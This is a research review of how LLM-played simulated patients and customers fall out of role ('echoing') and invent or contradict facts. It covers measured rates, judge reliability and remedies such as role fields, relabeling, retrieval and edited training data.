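Most simulated patients are now prompted models, so the evidence from fine-tuned ones covers only a small part of current practice. *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 studies that tested simulated patients, and in 20 of them the developers had done no fine-tuning. *Coexistence of AI Nurse and AI-Simulated Patient in Nursing Education* (Koike and Majima, 2026) found no fine-tuning in five of seven leading projects. For simulated chatbot users, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) calls a general model with role-playing instructions the dominant type.

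The prompted models in *Flipping the Dialogue* often failed to stay in their role, but the test required each to avoid a trap in a single reply. Whole conversations without a trap better indicate how a simulated patient would behave.

### Models that bargain with each other

Shekkizhar and colleagues collected more than 2,500 conversations between language models acting as customers and sellers. They tried 22 models and settings as the customer and three as the seller, for a total of 66 configurations, and had the pairs book hotel rooms, sell cars and buy industrial supplies. Each side had private instructions, tools and goals, and saw only the other's messages. For conversations that ended in a deal, GPT-4o judged whether either side had at any point taken on the other's language, perspective or aims, which the researchers call *echoing*.

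Averages for the different models ran from about 5% to 70% of conversations. The researchers also tested a medical checkup, with the customer models as patients:

| Model playing the customer or patient | Echoing when bargaining | Echoing in the checkup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the domain | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | none found |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average | none found |
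| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | none found |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 15–18% (both Gemini 2.5 models) |

Models playing the customer slipped out of their role more often than models playing the seller. One customer, played by OpenAI's o3, was supposed to buy battery cells. When the supplier said it had no details of them, the customer wrote the sales proposal itself, offering 100,000 cells at $3.20 each. In a car sale, the buyer offered to include a backup camera for the dealer, and the dealer accepted.

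A benchmark that checks only whether the deal went through would still count such a conversation as a success. Of all the conversations, 93.2% ended in a deal. That rate doesn't show that echoing is harmless to the task, because the judge never examined the other 6.8%, where echoing may have been more common.

The judge's verdicts hold up fairly well. AI researchers reviewed a sample with roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations, and agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of them. They confirmed 86.7% of the flagged ones, and the published figures imply that they found echoing in about 4.4% of the rest. If the judge flags a share f of all conversations, the rate that people would find is therefore roughly

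0.867f + 0.044(1 − f)

Correcting for the judge's errors changes a reported rate of 70% to 62% and a reported 5% to 8.5%. The correction is rough because the paper gives the sample as 150 conversations but its percentages fit 90, and because the judge's errors may differ from model to model. The gap between the best and worst models is still far too large for those errors to explain.

### When the roles slip, and what fails to prevent it

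On average, echoing began at the customer's or seller's turn 7.6, and it became more likely as the conversation went on. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the model's attention to its instructions may decay. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B also drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself.

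But the bargaining conversations were only about nine turns long, so turn 7.6 is also roughly when the deal closes. The seller then confirms the details, and a customer who repeats them can easily sound like the seller. In one example, the hotel confirmed a booking for "Mr. Smith", and the customer, Mr. Smith, replied with the same confirmation and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" An experiment would need deals that close at different times to separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of closing the deal.

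Reasoning did little to reduce echoing. Models that reason before they answer echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that don't, and the rate was almost identical at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The reasoning that the researchers could read rarely mentioned the assigned role, and mentioning it did not always prevent echoing. In one run, o3's reasoning included the phrase "As a customer agent" and a plan to ask for quotes, but the run ended with the customer writing a supplier's proposal.

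More detailed role instructions made a modest difference to some models and almost none to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which stayed between 64% and 73%. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe their strongest version as an explicit instruction against echoing. The hotel version specifies whose interests the customer should represent and that the hotel's revenue is not the customer's concern, but it includes no direct instruction such as "do not speak as the hotel." A more direct instruction might have worked better, so the result doesn't establish the limit of what a prompt can do.

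The prompts may have caused some of the echoing. In the basic hotel version, the customer is a "customer agent" that books a room on behalf of a human and earns a commission. It talks to the hotel, but a chat model usually receives its partner's messages in the slot reserved for the person it serves. In one reasoning trace, Gemini 2.5 Pro planned to report the booking details "back to the user", as if the hotel were its client. "I've saved that offer for you" is a sensible thing to tell the person who wanted the room. Some of the echoing may therefore come from confusion about who is listening rather than who is speaking. This can't explain the welcome to the Business Center Hotel, which only the hotel could give.

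### Doctor and patient

In the checkup, the judge found echoing only in GPT-5 (2%), the Gemini 2.5 models (15–18%) and Llama 3.1 8B (30%). The mistakes resembled those Kane and colleagues had noticed in DialoGPT. In one conversation, the doctor ordered tests for a patient with diabetes, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The patient then interpreted its own blood sugar readings in the second person, explaining that "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like". The doctor thanked it for the details and carried on.

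Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's authority keeps the two roles apart. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026), which simulates the crews in nuclear accidents, offers some indirect support. A moderating program had to correct the models less often in the Chernobyl scenario, where the chain of command was clearer, than in the Three Mile Island one. But the two accidents also unfolded at different speeds. Authority also can't fully explain the checkup results, since Llama 3.1 8B did worse there than in bargaining. The roles may also stay apart for simpler reasons. A patient speaks for herself and has no client to confuse with the doctor, and a checkup has no deal for both sides to confirm.

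The low rates are encouraging for models prompted to play patients, but they are less certain than the bargaining rates because the human reviewers checked only the bargaining conversations. If the judge missed echoing in the checkup conversations as often as it did in the bargaining ones, the true rate could be around 4% even where the reported rate is zero. A trainee who practices with the patient twenty times might then encounter echoing once.

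### Making each reply state its role

Changing the reply format worked much better than giving instructions. Shekkizhar and colleagues required each model to fill in two fields, first a short description of its own role and then its message, and only the message was passed to the other side. Each model therefore restated its role just before writing its message and could draw on that description as it wrote.

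With this format, echoing fell to 9% across 24 configurations of GPT and Sonnet models. The test excluded the Gemini models, which were among the worst affected, because they could not combine tools with a fixed reply format. The fair comparison for the 9% is therefore the rate for the same GPT and Sonnet models when they replied freely, not the 70% at the top of the original range or the averages of 32.8% and 37.7%, which include Gemini. The researchers plot that rate without stating the number, and describe the reduction as drastic. GPT-4o had averaged about 33% across the three domains, so its rate could fall a long way, but GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 had mostly been around or below 10% already.

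The timing of the reminder seems to matter. In another attempt, the researchers added a reminder of the model's role to its own earlier messages every few turns, which made things worse. One customer first told its partner, as if it were the hotel, that the reservation was confirmed, and then copied the reminder "You are a customer agent" into its visible reply. The reminder came after the mistake and looked like part of the conversation, whereas the role field came before each message and stayed hidden from the partner.

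The role field resembles the most effective single remedy in the fantasy game, where the network used its character's profile again as it generated each word. Both reintroduce the role during generation, but the role field requires no change to the network, so a developer can use it with a commercial model.

### Whether naming a role is a schema

Programmers would call the two-field format a schema, but this is yet another sense of the word. Like a dialogue schema, the format identifies a participant, but it has no steps, conditions or goals. Its role field labels a single reply much as SOPHIE's schema labels each episode "me" or "you". SOPHIE's designers assigned those labels, though, while a bargaining model writes its own role and could write the wrong one.

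The experiment supports the narrow case for schemas, that an explicit record of who is speaking reduces role confusion, but not the broader claim that a plan for the conversation is necessary, because the bargaining models had none.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, found an even larger effect from labels alone. They had one model play a client seeking advice and another play a listener, using GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine pairings. In the ordinary version, the client received the conversation so far with standard speaker labels. In the other, the program relabeled the same messages from the client's point of view, as "self" and "partner". For each pairing, two people reviewed a random sample of 50 conversations with the standard labels and every conversation with the new ones. Echoing ranged from 9% to 82% across the pairings with the standard labels and fell to zero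 in all nine with the new ones.

In a typical lapse in the standard version, a client overwhelmed by financial planning heard one suggestion from the listener and then asked, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Luo and Laban first explain that a shared transcript can put the partner's words where a chat model's own would normally go, so the model continues in the partner's role. They also suspect that assistant training makes the client more likely to give advice, and that each model then copies the other's lapses. The relabeling addresses the first cause most directly, and its success suggests that much of the echoing in their standard version came from how the program presented the history, which any builder can fix.

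This fix would probably not have removed the echoing in the bargaining study, where each model already had its own version of the history. The listener in Luo and Laban's experiment also had an unusually vague role, much less distinct than a doctor's. It was told to chat as a peer and avoid structured advice, which left room for the client to become the adviser.

### A simulated client for trainee counselors

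In *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training*, Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht (2026) tested a prompted model, Vicuna-13B, in a role closer to a patient's. Their program plays people who seek help online, such as a mother who suspects her son smokes marijuana. Vicuna-13B is small and old by current standards.

They assembled 164 test cases, each with an earlier conversation and a new message from the counselor. Some messages asked for facts that were missing from the client's description, and some repeated an earlier question. Another 54 were meant to throw the model off, for example by asking for the longest river in the world, recommending that the mother lock up her son, or telling her not to waste the counselor's time. Three people and GPT-4 rated whether each reply suited the client:

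| Rater | Consistent with the client | Partly consistent | Not consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 87.8% | 11.0% | 1.2% |
| Person 2 | 90.2% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| Person 3 | 80.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.9% | 9.8% | 24.4% |

Human raters judged an old model with only a prompt to be consistent in about 80 to 90% of its replies, even though a third of the messages were deliberately odd. Consistency covered more than role confusion, and some clients lost marks for showing too little emotion, as when one answered a dismissal from the counselor with "Okay, thanks for the help." The ratings don't show how many clients began to counsel. Each case tested only one reply, so the test could not detect a slow drift over a long conversation.

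GPT-4's figure was much lower mostly because it, in effect, mistakenly marked the client down for the counselor's behavior. More than 65% of the replies it called inconsistent followed one of the odd messages, and its explanations usually criticized the counselor for being rude, unethical or off topic. In an earlier test without such messages, GPT-4 and the human raters each accepted more than 89% of replies.

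The human raters were not a firm standard either. Their agreement on consistency, measured by *Krippendorff's alpha*, which has the same scale as kappa, was only 0.28. This can happen even when raters usually give the same answer. Suppose two people each call 90% of replies consistent, but choose them at random. They will still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the replies. If they actually agree on 87%, they have covered only

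(0.87 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.28

of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. The raters in the study agreed on most of the good replies and seldom on which ones were bad. Since role drift is a count of bad replies, this is the kind of disagreement that matters most. In a second experiment, people sorted several models' replies to the same message side by side, and alpha rose to 0.60. Comparison seems to make the judgment easier, though it gives a ranking of models and not a rate of failure.

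### How far to trust an automatic judge

The choice of judge can change a measured rate considerably. When Shekkizhar and colleagues had four models judge the same sample of bargaining conversations, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0%, an open model listed as GPT-120B in 38.3%, Claude Haiku in 40.9% and GPT-4.1 in 46.2%. The error rates from their human review suggest that people would have found echoing in about 27.5% of the sample, almost exactly GPT-4o's figure, so the other three judges probably overcounted it. Shekkizhar and colleagues instead conclude that GPT-4o was conservative and that their published rates may be too low.

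False alarms are especially damaging when the true rate is low. In conversations with standard labels, people confirmed 97.4% of the cases that Luo and Laban's judge flagged. But the judge also flagged between 3% and 24% of the relabeled conversations, in which people found no echoing. With a judge like this, a builder could eliminate role confusion and still measure it in up to a quarter of conversations. The two highest false alarm rates came from pairings in which DeepSeek played the listener, so a comparison between models could reflect how writing style affects the judge.

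Model judges can also miss failures. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) had a model grade simulated customers against detailed written criteria. For telephone support tasks, they could also check the program's records to see whether the customer had done what it was told. The customer had skipped a required action in 54 of 658 conversations, but the judge passed 23 of those 54 on every criterion.

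These errors matter in practice because some builders now use a judge to control the simulation while it runs. In *DischargeBench*, a small model checks each line from the simulated patient. For a minor or moderate fault, it adds a correction to the patient's instructions. For a severe one, such as sustained drift out of character, it discards the line and has the patient try again, up to twice by default. A false alarm could remove a good reply, such as a well-informed patient's remark about a side effect, and make the patient less realistic.

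Overall agreement with people is thus not enough to validate a judge. Researchers also need to know how often it flags conversations in which people find nothing wrong, preferably for each model and each kind of role. A simple rating scale also won't detect rare lapses. Koike and Majima had ten nursing teachers assess fine-tuned simulations of a nurse and a patient, and all ten gave the top mark for keeping to the role. This is encouraging, but the marks reflect overall impressions and don't show how often the simulations slipped.

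### Measurements on newer models

The models in the bargaining study date from 2025 or earlier, and more recent tests mostly measure something other than role swapping. Jain and Sandhu had seven models play customers of telephone companies, airlines, shops and banks in 375 tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the customer service agent. In 24.4% of the conversations where GPT-5.5 succeeded, the customer had broken its instructions. The best of the seven, Gemini 3.5 Flash, met every criterion in 86% of conversations, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 60%.

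The most common fault was giving information too early. One customer opened by stating his name and telephone number before anyone asked, but he was still acting as a customer. The criteria covered customers who anticipated the agent's diagnosis, which comes close to doing the agent's job, but they had no category for a customer who starts serving the agent, so the 24.4% figure is not an estimate of role confusion.

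Serious faults were much rarer in *τ-Knowledge* (2026). Two people with customer service experience checked 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made an error that could have prevented a competent agent from completing the task. Most role confusion would not count as an error by this standard, because the bargaining customers who spoke as hotel staff still got their rooms. A completed task is also weak evidence that the simulated user behaved properly. When *ARGUS* (2026) treated success as a sign of proper behavior, the false positive rate reached 64.7% with the weakest combination of simulator and model.

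The best recent figure for role switching is still the upper limit of 0.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol as a simulated chatbot user, in conversations with at most a few user messages. There appears to be no published test of role switching for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. Results from older models are a poor basis for guessing how these would do, because the range from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash in the bargaining study was so wide.

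## Measured invention and self-contradiction in dialogue models

A simulated patient that never speaks as the doctor can still get her own history wrong. Kane and colleagues based their claim that end-to-end models tend to state false or contradictory things on *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the chatbot BlenderBot. That paper shows that both failures happen but gives no rate for either.

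Roller and colleagues collected 100 conversations with each version of the chatbot, all starting from "Hi!" and lasting at least 14 turns. Judges compared conversations in pairs for how engaging and how human they were. On engagement, the version with 2.7 billion parameters beat Meena, an earlier Google chatbot, in 75% of comparisons and nearly tied with people (49% to 51%).

The paper gives only selected examples of false and contradictory statements. In a conversation with a crowd worker, BlenderBot wrongly said that two survival games had the same makers. When the researchers asked it about Wojciech Zaremba, an AI researcher born in Poland, it described an Italian football player. The researchers found such errors easy to provoke but saw them "relatively rarely" in the workers' conversations, probably because small talk seldom requires facts. They also observed that larger models contradicted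 themselves less often, which is some evidence against the idea that self-contradiction is inherent to end-to-end models.

The engagement scores cannot be used to measure accuracy. Another version of the chatbot retrieved text from Wikipedia before replying and described Zaremba correctly, but it beat Meena in only 61% of comparisons.

### Whether the data or the model is to blame

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, counted unsupported statements in human conversations and in the replies of models trained on them. They used three collections of conversations in which crowd workers discussed a topic with a relevant passage in front of them. The best known is Wizard of Wikipedia, where one person (the "wizard") uses a Wikipedia passage to talk with a curious partner.

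Two linguists compared 200 human replies from each collection with the passage and put each reply in one of five classes:

- supported, if everything in it follows from the passage
- unsupported, if the passage does not bear it out, even if it is true
- partly unsupported, if it mixes the two
- generic, such as "Sounds good"
- uncooperative, if it follows from the passage but does not properly answer the other person

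The linguists agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89 on Wizard of Wikipedia). They then classified replies from three models, each fine-tuned on the same collections. GPT-2 simply received the passage and the conversation as text. DoHA processed the passage separately, and CTRL used control labels intended to keep its replies close to the passage. The shares of wholly or partly unsupported replies were:

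| Collection | People | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG (films) | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

Both the data and the model contributed to the unsupported content. More than 60% of the human replies contained some, so a model that imitated them perfectly would produce it just as often. GPT-2's rate was 15 to 19 percentage points higher than that of its training data, a difference too large to be chance with 200 replies behind each figure. The smaller increases for DoHA on the first two collections could be chance.

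The share of GPT-2's replies that were wholly unsupported also rose, from 19.7% to 66.0% on Wizard of Wikipedia, while mixed replies became rarer. The paper's text gives the rise in wholly unsupported replies as 19.2 points, but its figures show that this is the rise in wholly unsupported and mixed replies combined.

These percentages are much higher than a rate of false statements would be, because the scheme counts opinions and personal experiences as unsupported. These made up more than half of what the linguists marked in all three collections. A wizard who says "I love green" says something the passage does not support, but misleads no one. A virtual patient needs to express fear or irritation that her case does not specify, but she should not add a course of treatment.

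A model can also invent less than the people it learned from. On Wizard of Wikipedia, CTRL's rate of invention was 26 points lower than theirs, largely because it copied from the passage. The linguists classed 42% of its replies as uncooperative. A simulated patient built this way might recite its case notes regardless of what the doctor asked.

Rates from different studies are hard to compare because each study defines invented content in its own way. In a pilot study for *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* (2022), reviewers judged that 51% of BART's replies on Wizard of Wikipedia were hallucinated. One such reply described Leonardo DiCaprio as probably the best-known composer of classical music. But the 51% also includes replies that began "I don't know, but I do know that" and continued with something vague about the topic. These made up 6% of all replies, and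 most people would not call them inventions.

### Correcting the training conversations

If the data is part of the problem, correcting it should help. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FaithDial*, had workers rewrite the wizard's unsupported replies in about 5,600 conversations. The standard was strict. A reply u is *faithful* to a set of facts K if some non-empty part of K guarantees that u is true:

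there is a non-empty Γ ⊆ K such that Γ ⊨ u

The workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies. In a check of 500 replies, 94.4% were faithful after editing, compared with 20.9% in the original collection.

The researchers then fine-tuned T5 separately on the original and the edited conversations. People found invented content in 55.8% of replies after the original training and 23.2% after the edited training, even though the edited collection was about a third as large. The replies also became more engaging and cooperative, so the model had not simply learned to copy or say less. Also training the model to tell faithful replies from altered ones reduced the rate to 19.9%.

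T5 is a single network that composes every reply, so this improvement of more than half did not require a dialogue schema. But it still invented something in a fifth of its replies, which is far too often for a virtual patient.

The tests also included DialoGPT, which Kane and colleagues compared with SOPHIE. An automatic classifier flagged invented content in 59.4% of DialoGPT's replies after the original training and 5.6% after the edited training. The 5.6% figure is probably far too low, because the same classifier flagged only 4.3% of T5's replies when people found invention in 23.2%. Still, the direction of the change suggests that how much DialoGPT invents depends heavily on how its developers prepare the training conversations.

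Models trained on the edited conversations also learned to admit when the passage did not contain an answer. The best of them responded properly to 83.2% of unanswerable questions, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on the original data. The two models also used different training methods, so the data may not account for the whole gap. The edited conversations would need changes before they could be used to train a virtual patient. In one, the wizard explains that it cannot surf because it is "just your virtual bot", which would take a patient out of role. A virtual patient's training examples would need to show a patient who forgets things or was never told them.

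### Looking up facts before replying

Another remedy is *retrieval*, in which the program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant ones along with the conversation. The search turns the conversation and every document into lists of numbers, and selects the documents whose numbers fit the conversation best. In one common version, the model weighs the replies it would give after reading each document:

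P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(z | conversation) × P(reply | conversation, z)

where the sum runs over the retrieved documents z. Another version recalculates this mixture for every token, so a single sentence can combine material from several documents.

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, tested this with BART on Wizard of Wikipedia topics that were absent from its training conversations. Researchers from their laboratory checked 100 replies from each version for factual errors:

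| Version | Documents | Replies with a factual error | Engaging replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | none | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| Weighing whole replies | 5 | 9.6% | 71.2% |
| Mixing at every token | 5 | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| Mixing at every token | 25 | 21.5% | 81.9% |
| Reading all documents together | 5 | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Reading all documents together | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% |

Every version with retrieval made far fewer errors than BART alone. BART wrote that the French footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams, but gave the correct birth year, 1977, when it had retrieved documents. Replies became somewhat less engaging in most versions with retrieval, sometimes because they relied too heavily on the documents.

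When the model was given 25 documents together instead of five, its error rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8%, perhaps because there were more facts to mix up. Retrieval can also only be as accurate as its sources. One version called Henry the current manager of Monaco, which was true when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made but no longer was.

An explicit store of facts, separate from the network, thus prevented most of the errors without any plan for the conversation. A virtual patient's case usually fits into a current model's input, so including it in the prompt replaces retrieval. Retrieval becomes useful when the patient has years of hospital notes.

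### Catching self-contradictions

A reply can match every document and still conflict with what the speaker said earlier. In an example from *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020), a chatbot says it is a stay-at-home mom. When asked how many children it has, it answers that it has none yet but plans to get married soon.

To train a detector, they had workers continue existing conversations so that the last line contradicted an earlier one, which produced 17,713 examples. They compared two ways of using a network to judge a new line. It could read the whole conversation at once, or it could compare the new line with each of the speaker's earlier lines separately and keep the highest score:

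contradiction score = max f(uᵢ, uₙ)

where uₙ is the new line, uᵢ is any earlier line by the same speaker, and f is the network's estimate that the two conflict.

On conversations that people had written for the test, the method that read everything at once was correct 96.9% of the time, against 93.2% for the line-by-line method. On conversations between people and chatbots, the line-by-line method did better, at 84.7% against 70.0%. When the researchers removed each contradiction by deleting the earlier lines that created it, the network that read everything still reported a contradiction in about two thirds of these conversations, apparently because it had learned what workers' contradictory lines tend to look like.

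The line-by-line detector did better because its designers built in the fact that people contradict their own statements. This small piece of explicit structure sits outside the model that writes the replies. A builder could probably extend it to also compare each new line with every sentence of the patient's case. But the method misses conflicts that depend on what the other speaker said.

The detector did much worse on full conversations, where contradictions are rare. Of the 8,933 utterances in the logs, 381 (about 4%) were contradictions. The detector caught 74% of these, about 283, but also flagged roughly 900 other utterances, so only 24% of its flags were correct. The researchers had told some workers to goad the chatbots into contradicting themselves, so 4% is not a natural rate.

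Nie and colleagues also used the detector to choose among BlenderBot's candidate replies. Human judges found that this reduced the share of contradictory replies from 38.3% to 32.0% when the candidates were the most probable ones, and from 31.8% to 25.6% when BlenderBot sampled them more randomly. The detector flagged only 1.1% of the chosen replies in the second case, so it overrated replies that it had selected, as did a classifier in the work on mistaken identity.

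These human figures show that choosing among a model's own candidates removes only a modest share of its contradictions. Roller and colleagues had described the model tested here as contradicting itself only occasionally. The figures don't refute that description, because half of the test conversations came from points where a chatbot had already contradicted itself.

### Teaching a model facts it does not know

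Fine-tuning on conversations exposes a model to many facts it has not seen before. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona et al., 2024) tested whether this makes the model less accurate about other things.

The researchers first tested which factual questions Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer. They asked each question with ten different prompts, collecting the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. If none of these was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. The answer to "Who founded Science of Mind?" was classed as well known, while the answer to "Where is Benedict located?" was classed as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on questions outside its training set.

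The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, when performance peaked, it had learned few of them and they did little harm. With longer training, each unknown fact it learned made its other answers worse. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

where k is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a share of the training set, and u is the same for unknown examples. The harm was greatest for a copy trained only on unknown facts. Between the early stopping point and the end of 50 passes, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. On questions that the original model had reliably answered, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

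Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in newer open models and found ways to avoid most of it. In a small Qwen model, ordinary fine-tuning on equal numbers of known and unknown facts reduced accuracy on other well-known facts by about 15 points from its peak. Training on known facts alone did not cause this loss, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause.

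The loss was only about two points with *self-distillation*, which penalizes the model for moving too far from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. When the new facts are not needed, the researchers could instead train only the network's attention layers. The model then learned how to answer the questions but almost none of the unknown facts, and it kept its accuracy on the facts it already knew.

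Kaplan and colleagues also examined why new facts do this damage. After the model learned that an imaginary city called Bergadena is in Greece, it began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same thing about a place called "Loc_fcfb42" did not cause these mistakes, and even a million facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting. New facts therefore seem to interfere with old ones that the network represents in a similar way.

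Both experiments suggest a risk in training a virtual patient on real patients' transcripts, though neither used such transcripts. Transcripts are full of doses, dates and family details that no model could know beforehand, and cancer patients resemble each other much more than random codes resemble cities. A model trained for many passes on them may memorize one patient's details and attach them to another, or become less reliable about medicine in general. The comparison is loose because the experiments tested facts about named things, while a transcript's details belong to a person the model cannot identify.

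The risk should be smaller if each transcript comes with its patient's case, because the model can then read the dose instead of memorizing it. Stopping early or training only the attention layers could also help. Kane and colleagues gave DialoGPT no cases, so their training data had the form that these results suggest is risky.

### Current rates in simulated patients

*Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education* (Li and Lutfi, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of patients simulated by language models, published up to August 2025. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 0.31% to 5%, far below those in the 2021 and 2022 studies, but the evidence is uneven. Evaluations typically involved 10 to 50 students and three to ten experts, the studies defined their measures differently, and Li and Lutfi rated only six of the 39 as high quality.

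Three newer projects provide more specific counts:

- *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) describes a patient who answers from a profile with labeled fields and otherwise says that she doesn't know or isn't sure. Three people checked all 265 of her replies in 45 conversations.
- Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, built patients with depression from real health records and had a language model check 8,210 medical details that they mentioned. The simulator links its answers to numbered facts in the patient's profile.
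- *VeriSim* (2026) simulates patients who communicate poorly, for example by wandering off the subject. Two people evaluated whole conversations.

| Project | What the reviewers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Think Like a Doctor* | Replies that contradicted the profile | 0.75% |
| Shawon and colleagues | Medical details with no support in the profile | 2.3% |
| Shawon and colleagues | Medical details that were inaccurate | 1.1% |
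| *VeriSim* | Conversations with an invented symptom or a conflict with the case | 6.7% |

These rates have different units, so the highest is not necessarily the worst. If the conversations in *VeriSim* had ten patient replies each and the errors were independent, 6.7% of conversations would correspond to about 0.7% of replies, close to the 0.75% in *Think Like a Doctor*. That 0.75% is only two replies, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.7%. It measures contradictions of the profile, so it might not include added details that conflict with nothing.

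Shawon and colleagues counted unsupported details separately from inaccurate ones and found twice as many unsupported ones. Most of the unsupported details were incidental medicines and minor symptoms. If the 8,210 details came from all 500 simulated conversations, the patient mentioned about 16 per conversation and added an unsupported one in roughly every second or third conversation. Some additions would make no difference to a trainee, but an extra medicine could matter a great deal in a case about drug interactions. The language model that checked the details agreed substantially with human reviewers (a kappa of 0.78), so the overall pattern is probably right even if the exact figures are not.

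At an error rate of 0.75% per reply, about 14% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one error, and at 5% per reply, 64% would. These rates are much better than those of models from DialoGPT's generation, but they fall short of the guarantee that a carefully checked script can offer.

Other projects use measures that cannot provide a rate. In *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviewing, the patient's instructions forbid any symptom, medicine, test result, date or event outside the information supplied for the question, and experts score each conversation for fidelity to the profile. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its cases from real outpatient visits and uses a language model to grade factual consistency from 1 to 5. That single grade covers wrong medical information, invented content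 and contradictions, so a patient who invents an allergy could get the same mark as one who denies an operation she mentioned earlier.

A low rate can also mean that the questions were easy. If the doctor asks only about things in the case, the model can answer without inventing anything. When a question goes beyond the case, the patient in *Think Like a Doctor* claims not to know, which is safe but sometimes unrealistic.

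### Why a quiz does not test a patient

General chat models still differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions that they can answer from memory or decline. Its article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

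The firm calls this figure the hallucination rate, but it is not the share of all answers that are wrong. If a is the share of questions the model answers correctly and g is its rate of guessing on the rest, then

share of wrong answers = (1 − a) × g

A model that knows 70% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the other questions is wrong on about 18% of all questions, as is a model that knows only 30% and guesses on 25% of the rest. The guessing rate measures how often a model answers when it doesn't know, and training influences this rate by rewarding guesses.

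A quiz of this kind is *closed-book*, meaning that the model has no documents to consult and is tested on facts about the world. A simulated patient's answer is correct if it matches the case, even if it would be false of everyone else. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes a related distinction between casual conversation, where some invention may be acceptable, and conversation based on a given source, where a reader can check each statement against that source.

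Improving one ability could even weaken the other. A model with extensive knowledge of lung cancer can add a persistent cough that the case does not mention, and the addition will be convincing because that symptom usually accompanies the disease. A model with less knowledge might add something odd that a reviewer would notice. A model that guesses freely about obscure birthdays may still follow a written case very closely, because the case contains the answer.

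The quiz is most relevant when the doctor asks about something the case leaves out, since the model must then either make up an answer or decline to give one. In the quiz, a model without the answer should decline, but a simulated patient should usually be able to answer questions about her own children or her daily medicines. The builder has to decide whether the model may invent those answers. If it may, they must not interfere with the exercise and must stay the same for the rest of the conversation. A useful test would ask a simulated patient about details missing from her case, return to them several turns later, and count unsupported answers and changed answers separately.

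## Tests of language models placed inside a schema

In a *hybrid design*, a schema or a state tracker steers a language model that writes the patient's lines. If scripted patients avoid role confusion and invented content because of their plan rather than their prewritten wording, a hybrid should avoid these errors almost as well.

Details differ between systems, but a turn usually goes through most of these steps:

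1. The program interprets what the doctor said and updates its record of the conversation, such as which topics have come up and how far the patient trusts the doctor. If it misreads the question, the patient will answer a different one.
2. A schema or a set of rules uses this record to suggest a reply, or to select the facts that the patient may now reveal. Some questions ask for facts that nobody wrote down, and some remarks fit no rule.
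3. The language model writes the reply from these instructions and the recent conversation. Role confusion and invented content both enter mainly here, because this is where the words come from.
4. In some systems, a second model, or a second request to the same one, checks the reply and may demand another. The check can miss an error, and the new reply can contain a fresh one.
5. The program stores what the patient said for later turns. An invented detail then becomes part of her history, and a detail that the program fails to store can lead to a self-contradiction.

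### SOPHIE with a language model

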